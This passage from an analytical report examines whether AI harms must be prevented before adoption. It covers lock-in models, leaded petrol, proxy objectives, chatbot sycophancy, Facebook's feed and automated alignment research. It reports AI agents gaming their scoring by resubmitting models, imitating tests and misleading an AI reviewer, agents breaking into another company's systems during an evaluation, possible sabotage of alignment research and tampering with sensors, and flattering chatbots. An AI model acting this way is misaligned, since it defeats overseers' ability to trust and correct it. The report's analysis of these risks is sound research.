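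Suppose wholesalers are choosing between human and machine ordering. Half of them value human ordering 10 points more than machine ordering, and the other half the reverse. Each method also gains 1 point of value for every firm that has already adopted it. While the two methods have similar numbers of adopters, each firm follows its own preference. But if machine ordering happens to get more than 10 firms ahead, even firms that prefer human ordering choose machines, and every new firm then widens the lead. To get the next firm that prefers human ordering to choose it, a government would have to pay a subsidy worth more than the lead minus 10 points, and this amount rises by 1 point with each new adopter.

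With increasing returns, one method eventually takes every new customer, though it may not be the one that would have served people better in the long run. Otherwise, the market would settle at about half and half, and the effect of early luck would fade. A small push at the start can therefore achieve what a vast subsidy couldn't later. This is a good reason to choose early, provided people know which method to favor.

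This kind of lock-in isn't always permanent. Jedlička notes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War and moved towards a single standard after the Union victory. The customers in Arthur's model each choose once and never act together, but a government or a group of large buyers can coordinate a change. Economists also dispute how often a worse technology wins. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, but in 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the evidence that it had beaten a better layout.

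### When is it worth waiting?

Whether it makes sense to delay a choice that people may be unable to reverse depends on how likely a reversal is to succeed and whether people learn anything while they wait. A small example, with numbers invented for this report, shows this.

A technology yields 10 in each of two periods. It has a 0.2 chance of proving harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 100 in the second period unless people reverse it. If they do, the payoff for that period is 0. The chance of successful reversal is r.

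Adopting now yields 10 in the first period. In the second it yields 10 with a chance of 0.8, and it costs 100 with a chance of 0.2 × (1 − r). The expected total is:

10 + 8 − 20(1 − r) = 18 − 20(1 − r)

People who wait get nothing in the first period. If they then learn whether the technology is safe, they adopt it only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is better than adopting now only if r is below 0.5. At r = 0.9, adopting now is worth 16, twice as much as waiting. At r = 0.2, adopting now is worth only 2.

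Now suppose that waiting teaches nothing. People who adopt in the second period face the same gamble as before, and they have missed the 10 from the first. Adopting later is always worth 10 less than adopting now, however hard it is to reverse. (If r is below 0.1, adopting now is worth less than nothing, and people would do best never to adopt.)

Most real delays would teach people something about whether a technology is harmful, but not enough to be certain. If waiting exposes a harmful technology with probability q, then waiting and adopting only if no harm is found is better than adopting now when q(1 − r) is above 0.5. With r at 0.2, q has to be above 0.625. So a pause needs a plan for detecting harm, and the risk of being stuck is not enough to justify it. The five mechanisms give reasons to expect a low r for AI, but they don't help estimate q.

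In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the same trade-off for a whole economy. Each industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, the disaster arrives at a random time, and the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Some of the industries that have switched can then go back, but others cannot. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

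An industry should switch once its extra output today is greater than its expected loss from getting stuck. That expected loss multiplies four quantities:

- the current belief that the technology is dangerous
- the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is
- the chance that the industry can't switch back
- the long-run value of what it would then lose

As quiet years pass, the first quantity falls and the extra output rises. Industries with little to lose are likely to switch first, and adoption is likely to start slowly and then speed up.

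In the numerical example, people initially believe there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. A disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology would be stuck. The yearly damage would range from one to five times an industry's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. With these numbers, the formula gives a share of roughly 3 per cent of industries after 20 years and 29 per cent after 30.

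If the new technology grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because the potential damage grows faster too, and because so much of the benefit lies far in the future that a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it. This result holds when a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. In industries where the damage would be small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

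Without regulation, firms would adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then have no reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each industry could correct both problems. Where that isn't practical, a government could still help by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries, though it would need some idea of which those are.

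Acemoglu and Lensman warn of huge uncertainty about the numbers behind the 40 and 60 years, which aren't forecasts. Their assumptions also fit slow failure imperfectly. In their model, a disaster is obvious when it happens, so people have reason to grow more confident while none occurs. In a slow failure story, people lose control during quiet, prosperous years, so that confidence would be a mistake. The model also assumes that each industry's chance of getting stuck is fixed and independent of the others, but if the five mechanisms are right, that chance rises as more industries switch. Both differences suggest that adoption should be even slower.

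Their model also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people learn through use, so wider adoption makes a hidden harm more likely to show. Under this assumption, people should adopt faster if they can reverse adoption. This can be true even for someone who expects somewhat more harm than good, because a short period of losses provides knowledge they can use later. If adoption can't be reversed, someone who favours it should slow down, while someone who is against it may still have reason to try a limited amount.

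Gans thinks tests done outside real-world use are weakest where AI affects human behaviour. A social media algorithm could look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it. He also wants governments to fund alternative designs that have little commercial use now, because regulators who discover a harm late may otherwise have nothing to switch to.

A small trial can be better than either full adoption or waiting. In the two-period example, suppose that adopting a tenth as much in the first period is enough to reveal the truth. The trial is then worth 9 − 2(1 − r), which is 7.6 at r = 0.3, compared with 4 for full adoption now and −6 for waiting, learning nothing and then adopting. But small trials may miss slow failure, because one wholesaler's trial can go well even if it would be dangerous for every firm to delegate.

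### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's complaint about missing opposition is partly that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that counteracts it. His evidence is mostly historical. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers later attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots. In recent years people have gone on hunger strike against AI development, tried to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and bargained over AI through unions, as American screenwriters did in 2023.

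Jedlička expects resistance to grow. Many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier generations were. Psychologists have also found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often act to restore it. People respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect its development. A widespread prediction that people will lose control could therefore help prevent that loss.

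He also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so they are likely to adopt AI at different speeds. A country that kept its human experts could then help retrain people in one that hadn't, which would make it easier to reverse course.

The historical cases give the objection only moderate support. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters did better and won contract limits on the use of AI. But a strike works because employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need, and say automated police and surveillance could stop unrest before it put any pressure on a government. If they are right, protest can slow the change, but it becomes less effective over time. It would work best after people notice the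 change and before employers and governments can do without them. In many industries that choice would come late, because AI would already be in wide use.

Jedlička also concedes that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a government that suppressed the unrest might strengthen the existing order for decades. He warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only from the cases that turned out well. Societies have often corrected their course, but that doesn't guarantee they will do so with AI. His objection suggests that the future is less predictable and that people would have more chances to change course, but it doesn't show that they would succeed.

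### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason for calm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society enormously. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing useful products and from adopting them, and argue that adoption goes only as fast as people and organisations can change their habits. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and ways of working. Safety requirements slow adoption further in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

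In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor caution against mistaking wide use for heavy use. A survey from August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this amounted to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those numbers are now more than two years old. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI systems, because a company that can't control its systems will lose money and attract regulators. They advise building resilience so that society can absorb harms and respond as they appear. In a guide to the essay later that year, they stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

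If adoption is slow, several of the five mechanisms weaken. Experienced workers stay available longer, governments can compare industries and countries that have adopted AI with those that haven't, and people can learn from faults that occur elsewhere. In the two-period example, both r and q increase.

Slow failure stories assume that people have years to act but lack a reason to use them, since each step is profitable and the harm is hard to see. Clarke suggests that people might have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had come faster. With AI, very fast change could give people only one warning, while very slow change might produce no warning that anyone heeds. Clarke is unsure which is worse, but leans towards fast change being worse because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed.

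The expectation that companies will keep control for their own sake is persuasive when the harm falls on the company. A wholesaler will fix a system that orders rotten lettuce, but it has much less reason to care that its industry no longer trains buyers or that its lobbying has weakened a law. Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt too fast for the same reason. Human supervision also helps only while the supervisors can judge the work, which holding the job doesn't guarantee. Narayanan and Kapoor count concentration of power and the erosion of democracy among the serious risks of AI. They differ from the slow failure stories mainly in how much time and ability they think people will have to deal with these risks.

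### The case of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a useful test because both sides can cite it as evidence. In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. The following year, workers at plants that made the compound died of lead poisoning. Some cities and states banned the fuel, its makers suspended sales, and the American Surgeon General called a conference. In 1926 an expert committee found no good grounds for a ban, though it asked for further research, and sales resumed.

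Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that poisoning from leaded petrol would develop too gradually for people to notice. He expected that by the time the public and the government recognized the danger, nearly everyone would be using the fuel and many cars would run on nothing else. He was largely right. Industry-funded scientists dominated research on the subject for some forty years. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. The United States began to restrict leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

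Someone who trusts people to adapt can point to leaded petrol as evidence that wide adoption and strong lobbying don't make an arrangement permanent. Almost every driver had depended on the fuel, a profitable industry had defended it, and the authorities had once declared it acceptable. People still reversed course, and average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, mainly because of cleaner petrol and the end of lead solder in food cans.

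A pessimist can reply that it took about fifty years for the United States to begin removing lead from petrol and almost a century for the world to finish, even though the conditions for reversal were unusually good. Only some of the five mechanisms were at work. Drivers depended on the fuel, but the change could happen gradually as new cars that used unleaded petrol replaced old ones. A country that acted alone didn't fall far behind its neighbours. Refiners never forgot how to make petrol without lead. The industry influenced much of the research, but it couldn't control Patterson's instruments.

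Even the political obstacle became smaller. From the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins these converters. Carmakers that had once promoted the lead additive now needed unleaded fuel, so the industries that had benefited from lead were no longer united.

An AI system that recommends films is like leaded petrol in most of these respects. People could replace it gradually, and choosing a film takes no rare skills. AI that drafts a country's laws or directs its army could be much harder to remove, because rival states would keep theirs and the officials who once did the work might be gone.

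The early decision on leaded petrol didn't prevent the harm either. Officials examined the fuel within three years of its first sale, well before most drivers relied on it, but they couldn't yet detect what small doses did over a lifetime. The eventual reversal protected later generations but couldn't undo the damage to people who had breathed the exhaust as children, so it fell far short of the clean return to zero in the two-period example.

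## Can proxy objectives be fixed before competition spreads them?

Like the officials who first examined leaded petrol, developers who train an AI system on a proxy objective can miss what they cannot measure. They can count clicks, sales or satisfied users, but much of what people want is hard to count. On the upstream view, developers should correct such objectives before competition spreads the systems to every firm. This advice assumes that developers can find the faults beforehand and that repairs become much harder afterwards.

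### How a proxy goes wrong

Suppose the grocery wholesaler has ten units of resources. It spends *a* of them on cutting the cost of each order and *b* on keeping its suppliers in business. The true value to its owners is √a + √b, so the first unit spent on either purpose adds more than the tenth. The developers of the ordering system trained it to raise *a* alone, because the cost of an order is easy to measure. When the system starts work, the firm spends 2 units on costs and 5 on suppliers, and leaves 3 unspent.

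| Spent on costs (the proxy) | Spent on suppliers | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the system uses the idle units, so the proxy and the true value rise together. After that, it can cut costs further only by taking resources from the suppliers. The proxy keeps rising to 10, while the true value falls to 3.16, lower than when the system arrived.

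Anyone who evaluates the system early on will find that it works, and rivals will have good reason to copy it. Later comparisons can also mislead, because the true value stays above its starting level until the firm spends about 9.7 on costs. A director who asks only whether the firm is better off than before the system will keep concluding that it is until the suppliers have almost nothing left. By then the proxy has made 96 per cent of its total gain.

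*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people value many features of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. People give a machine a proxy objective that includes only some of these features, and the machine changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as it can. If this process settles, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. In the wholesaler's case, if any money still went to suppliers, the system could raise the proxy by moving a little of it to cutting costs, so the process would not have settled.

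This result alone doesn't show that the outcome is bad, since the missing features might matter very little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add two conditions under which the damage from pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually exceeds any limit. The first is that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (compactness, in mathematical terms). This holds, for instance, if people care less about each extra unit of a feature the more of it they have, and the features contribute separately to value and to cost. The second is that at least one missing feature can fall far enough to do the damage.

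One example of the model is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. True value rises, levels off and then drops quickly. The same thing happens with every other pair of features, so choosing the pair more carefully would not prevent the drop.

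The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the model but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee a loss. If the wholesaler had started by spending 1 on costs and 2 on suppliers, its true value would have risen from 2.41 to 3.16. The firm avoids a loss in this case because spending on suppliers can't go below zero. Compactness is also too strong because it rules out any measure of value that has a floor, and a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

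Neth proposes two other conditions. "Minimal Balance" holds if the best achievable state has more than the minimum of some feature that the proxy omits. In that case, pursuing the proxy to the end can't lead to the best outcome. "Actual Balance" holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If so, pursuing the proxy to the end is worse than doing nothing. The wholesaler that starts at 2 and 5 meets both conditions, and the one that starts at 1 and 2 meets only Minimal Balance.

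Actual Balance is the more useful of the two for thinking about slow failure, because people can assess it without knowing what an ideal world would look like. They only need to believe that some things nobody measures are in decent condition now and that losing them would outweigh the gains. That seems true of most societies. But Neth points out that these results concern the long run and give no rate. The decline might begin at once, without the pleasant early stretch, or it might begin in a month or a century.

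### Changing the objective while the system runs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a proxy that people can change. At regular intervals, people look at the world and then stop the machine, leave it alone or give it a new proxy. The researchers assume the machine never wastes resources, so whatever it takes from one feature it spends on another. If people always build the proxy from the features they care about most at that moment, each short interval leaves things better, and they can repeat this over many intervals.

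One condition is that the machine must change the world slowly enough for people to react. Suppose the wholesaler's directors review the system every month, and it has just reached 5 and 5. If it moves one unit a month, they will find the firm at 6 and 4 at the next review, with a true value of 4.45, and can reverse a trivial loss. If it moves five units a month, they will find nothing left for the suppliers. The machine must also not stop them from changing the proxy.

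In the model, nobody ever writes down the right objective, which is a problem for the view that people should get objectives right first. People do well by replacing a wrong objective often enough, and they make most of those replacements after the machine has started work. Before it starts, they need to have the ability to make them, which requires somebody to keep watching the suppliers, somebody with the power to intervene, and a system that works slowly enough for both.

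Neth doubts that people can usually meet even these demands. To know which features matter most at each moment, they would have to measure all of them, and they resorted to a proxy because they couldn't. He thinks a more modest plan is plausible, in which people pursue the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and then look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving. But a proxy's effects may be delayed, and a decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster. People may also have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a failing proxy. Using several proxies together helps, although all of them could miss the same thing.

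Another remedy is to limit how strongly a system optimises its objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) brings together several proposals for doing this. In the example, a system that stopped at 5 would have done only good.

Competition discourages all of these remedies. A wholesaler that pauses its system for a review, or tells it to stop at 5, has higher costs per order that quarter than a rival that doesn't. Customers see the rival's lower prices but not its suppliers. The case for acting before competition spreads a system therefore rests more on speed and the freedom to stop than on finding the perfect objective. A single firm can lose that freedom once its rivals have adopted the same system. In Christiano's 2021 story, for example, people patch their proxies successfully for years, until they can no longer tell what a measurement misses.

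### What users approve of

User approval is one of the most common proxies for a chatbot, and we now have evidence about what it leaves out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and rated them for three ways in which a conversation could leave a person less in charge of their own life: the chatbot might confirm a false belief, the person might leave moral judgements to it, or the person might let it make personal decisions or script personal messages.

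Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 76,000 a day assuming 100 million daily conversations. Milder cases clustered in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

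These figures measure a risk of harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations they found signs that a person had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they found signs that a person had acted against their own values. In one group of about fifty cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it. The summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, because the counts would miss people who never returned to the chat to complain.

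The more important result for proxies comes from a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, of all three kinds, received a higher than average share of thumbs up. Approval was also above average where people seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where they had acted on the chatbot's advice or taken over its moral judgements and the conversation contained signs of harm, because those signs often included regret. Low approval therefore signals harm when people notice that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't signal false beliefs, because the people who hold them don't recognise them as false.

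Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot rather than relying on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model with 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over someone's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and had the preference model pick the best from increasingly large sets of them. The rate of harmful answers changed little as the sets grew. This is better than we would expect from the ratings, but it also means that training against this model would leave the problem about the same.

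The study is limited to one company's chatbot, and all four of its authors have ties to Anthropic or to the research group and university behind *Gradual Disempowerment*. The raters saw single conversations and did not follow anyone over time. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

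Even so, the research shows that one kind of repair is only possible late. Before millions of people used chatbots, there were no conversations to search for signs of regret. Researchers could have guessed that users would like flattery, but not that the danger was about ten times greater in conversations about relationships than in those about software. They can now measure something that approval leaves out, and a company could add that measure to the objective.

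### Two companies that changed a proxy late

Facebook is a discouraging example. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive reading and watching. He expected people to spend less time on the site. The change was an attempt to replace a bad proxy when the site already had about two billion users.

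The new proxy was a points system. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. People comment at length when they are angry. Staff found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it now reached more people. One Polish party estimated that negative posts had risen from half to 80 per cent of its output.

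Facebook's researchers saw the problem and suggested repairs. The company's software had been boosting posts that it predicted long chains of people would reshare. In spring 2020, Facebook ended this boost for posts about politics and health, after tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. Staff proposed doing the same for other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling if the change would greatly reduce meaningful social interactions, the proxy it was meant to correct. The *Washington Post* reported a similar delay over the "angry" reaction, which at first counted for five times as much as a like. Facebook reduced its weight in steps and set it to zero only in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

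We know more about how slowly the company repaired the feed than about how much harm the feed did. In an experiment around the 2020 American election, the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months. The change had no measurable effect on their political attitudes, and they saw more material from untrustworthy sources. But a three-month trial can't undo what parties and publishers had already learned to write, so it provides little evidence about the feed's effect on politics as a whole.

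OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o was much faster. On 25 April 2025, the company updated the model, then the default in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Automated test results had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the update. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

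This resembles the wholesaler's early period on a smaller scale. The repair was easy because the flattery was obvious, one company controlled the model, and the company still had the previous version. If the model had become slightly more flattering each month, there might have been no outcry.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users objected that it restored the model for paying customers within days. It finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was a large group. Some of them described losing it as losing a friend or partner. Others simply preferred its writing, so the protest isn't evidence that the model had harmed them all. It does suggest that users can become a political obstacle to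 repair, as Clarke and Jedlička expect of companies and their workers, although here they only delayed the change.

The two companies had different reasons to act. OpenAI faced public ridicule because its product behaved foolishly with users. At Facebook, most of the harm fell on people outside the company, and the metric executives watched looked good. Both repairs required someone inside the company who was able and willing to change the objective, and Facebook was able to make the change years before it was willing to. Neither company had to return to an earlier stage of adoption.

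### Can better AI do the alignment work later?

If objectives can still be repaired late, people may be able to use AI to repair them. In a comment on Christiano's 2019 post, Shulman predicted that people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to build better aligned AI. Another reader replied that a partly aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. This reader thought the plan would work if people could check the system's solutions, but that supervising AI would then be fairly easy anyway. The reader also allowed that one system somewhat smarter than people and somewhat aligned might be enough to start a series in which each system helps build a better one, as long as alignment improved along with intelligence.

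Christiano was fairly hopeful about the early links in such a chain. He argued that most ways for an AI system to tamper with the sensors people rely on would pass through intermediate stages, where a weaker AI could spot hints of tampering. He expected this approach to stop working eventually, though "quite late".

The argument depends on whether mistakes are corrected. Suppose each generation of AI has a 95 per cent chance of aligning its successor properly. If errors are never corrected, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If people usually notice an error and go back a step, as Shulman assumes, the chance of ending with an aligned AI is much higher. In that case, early work on alignment is valuable mainly for getting the chain started and for making errors visible.

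Nobody could test any of this in 2019, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) have now tested part of it in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, try to correct ten known faults in small language models, including flattery, deception, inventing facts, and giving in to users who try to trick a model into helping with something harmful. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results but weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

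The scoring guarded against reliance on a single proxy. Each fault had three to five tests, each scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method closed. The program then combined the scores using the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. If a method closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third, an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent, but the geometric mean gives it zero. A separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. When Chen and colleagues had the agents work towards only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

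With several tests, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults on a further test that the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always helped in longer conversations in which an auditing tool called Petri tried to provoke bad behaviour. The methods reduced each fault but did not eliminate it. In two runs on flattery, for example, the full set-up closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

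Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience of AI safety for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. They received 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison is uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Costs were about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

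The part closest to Shulman's prediction involved a weaker model aligning a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable on a standard index. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65 per cent in the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment-related training. Petri was also both Sonnet 5's target and the measure of its success, so the 65 per cent is partly a score on a proxy.

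Chen and colleagues also found agents trying to exploit the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In 10, it built training data to imitate a test, and in 8 it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. (Some attempts involved more than one method.) The only cheating that reached the top three was a lucky resubmission. Chen and colleagues excluded the cheating from their results, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

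Such agents could speed up alignment work on faults that people can already describe and test. This supports the claim that the work can come later, since flattery in chatbots is one such fault. But a slow failure involves harm that nobody has a test for, so the agents would have no clear target to work toward. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem with new or rare faults. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than general ability, because a harmful pattern in work that lasts for days takes longer to observe than a wrong answer.

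Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe what could go wrong beyond that point. AI systems might sabotage the research, or they might fail to find a solution, though people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry most that honest systems could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems detect. People would then be confident that the next model was aligned when it wasn't. Bowkis and colleagues argue that convincing errors are likely because much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly to avoid this problem.

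The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that people must solve alignment before they adopt AI. Agents based on recent models can already do some of the work that people might have tried to finish in advance, at a fraction of the cost, and later models will probably do more. But the agents depended on people who had decided what counted as deception or flattery and had built tests for them, in some cases years earlier. If people lose the ability to define and test for such behavior because they expect better AI to handle everything, they will have no way to check whether it has.

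### Handing over tasks and handing over authority

For many uses of AI, it is too late to fix proxy objectives before adoption. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and companies have ranked posts and videos by predicted engagement for well over a decade. A US Census Bureau survey found that fewer than 4 per cent of American firms used AI in autumn 2023. The share is now roughly a fifth, though part of the increase comes from a broader survey question.

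Most firms have handed over less to AI than readers might infer from such figures. In an international survey published by McKinsey in 2025, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one part of its business, but only 23 per cent said it was expanding its use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. That share has probably grown since, but firms that let an agent draft contracts still usually have a person sign them.

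An organisation hands over a task when it lets an AI system do the work. It hands over authority when the system can commit the organisation without anyone's approval, or when nobody else can change the system's objective. OpenAI's users had come to rely on GPT-4o for many tasks, but the company still had authority over the model and could withdraw an update in days. Facebook's managers had authority over the feed the whole time they declined to exercise it. If either company had lost that authority, for example because a contract or a rival's speed left it no room to intervene, learning of the fault later would have helped it much less.

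AI is already widely used for tasks such as writing, coding and recommending, so it is largely too late to choose the proxy objectives for these tasks before adoption. Developers can still correct the proxies, and they now have better measurements and cheaper help than anyone had before adoption. People can mostly still decide early how much authority to give AI systems. Few governments let an AI system decide a prison sentence, grant an asylum claim or order an attack without a person's approval, and few companies let one set its own budget.

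The boundary is already blurred in AI research. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, people chose the faults and the tests, but an AI monitor approved or rejected each method before it ran, and other AI models looked for cheating afterwards. The wholesaler reached the same stage when a second system took over the buyers' weekly checks. Chen and colleagues had a sensible reason to use AI for this, because there were 1,601 methods to read. They also required a written explanation of every method so that a person could review it later, but that safeguard works only as long as somebody has the time and knowledge to read the explanations.

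## Are institutions and laws built before a crisis or after one?

The people who read those explanations need salaries, and they need someone with the power to act on what they find. That takes institutions and laws. On the upstream view, both should be in place before a crisis. Legislators tend to pass safety laws after a disaster, but a law that passes within months of one often began as a bill written years earlier.

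### Windows, disasters and ideas lying around

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington in the late 1970s to learn why some proposals suddenly succeed. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three mostly independent processes. Officials notice problems and later stop paying attention to them. Specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. Elections and changes in public mood affect what politicians are willing to do. A policy window is a period in which someone can bring the three together by attaching an existing proposal to a problem that officials have just noticed. Windows close quickly, so there is rarely time to write a good proposal from scratch.

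In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how "focusing events" affect policy. He defined these as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The harm is concentrated in a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, Congress heard from an organised community of seismologists and engineers who wanted research and stronger buildings, and it discussed prevention. There was no comparable community for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief. Disasters draw attention to a problem, but people need to have prepared beforehand to turn that attention into prevention.

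The economist Milton Friedman wrote in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw his job as developing alternatives and keeping them available until politicians wanted them. For example, he had argued for floating exchange rates since the early 1950s, and the major economies adopted them in 1973, when the system of fixed rates collapsed.

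If Friedman is right, people prepare before a crisis but decide only once it comes. The upstream view would then be wrong about when people decide but right that much of the work has to happen early. Someone who expects no serious AI law until after a disaster would still have good reason to draft one now. But preparing early helps only if people can still act when the crisis comes, and the ideas they prepared may not suit it.

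### Two disasters and two stalled bills

In the autumn of 1937, more than a hundred Americans, many of them children, died after taking a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the product for safety, and the law of 1906 didn't require a test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine mainly because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it didn't.

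Congress passed a new drug law the following June. It could act so quickly because a bill to replace the 1906 law had been before it since 1933, held up by opposition from manufacturers. But only after the deaths did legislators add what became the law's most important rule, that a company must give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

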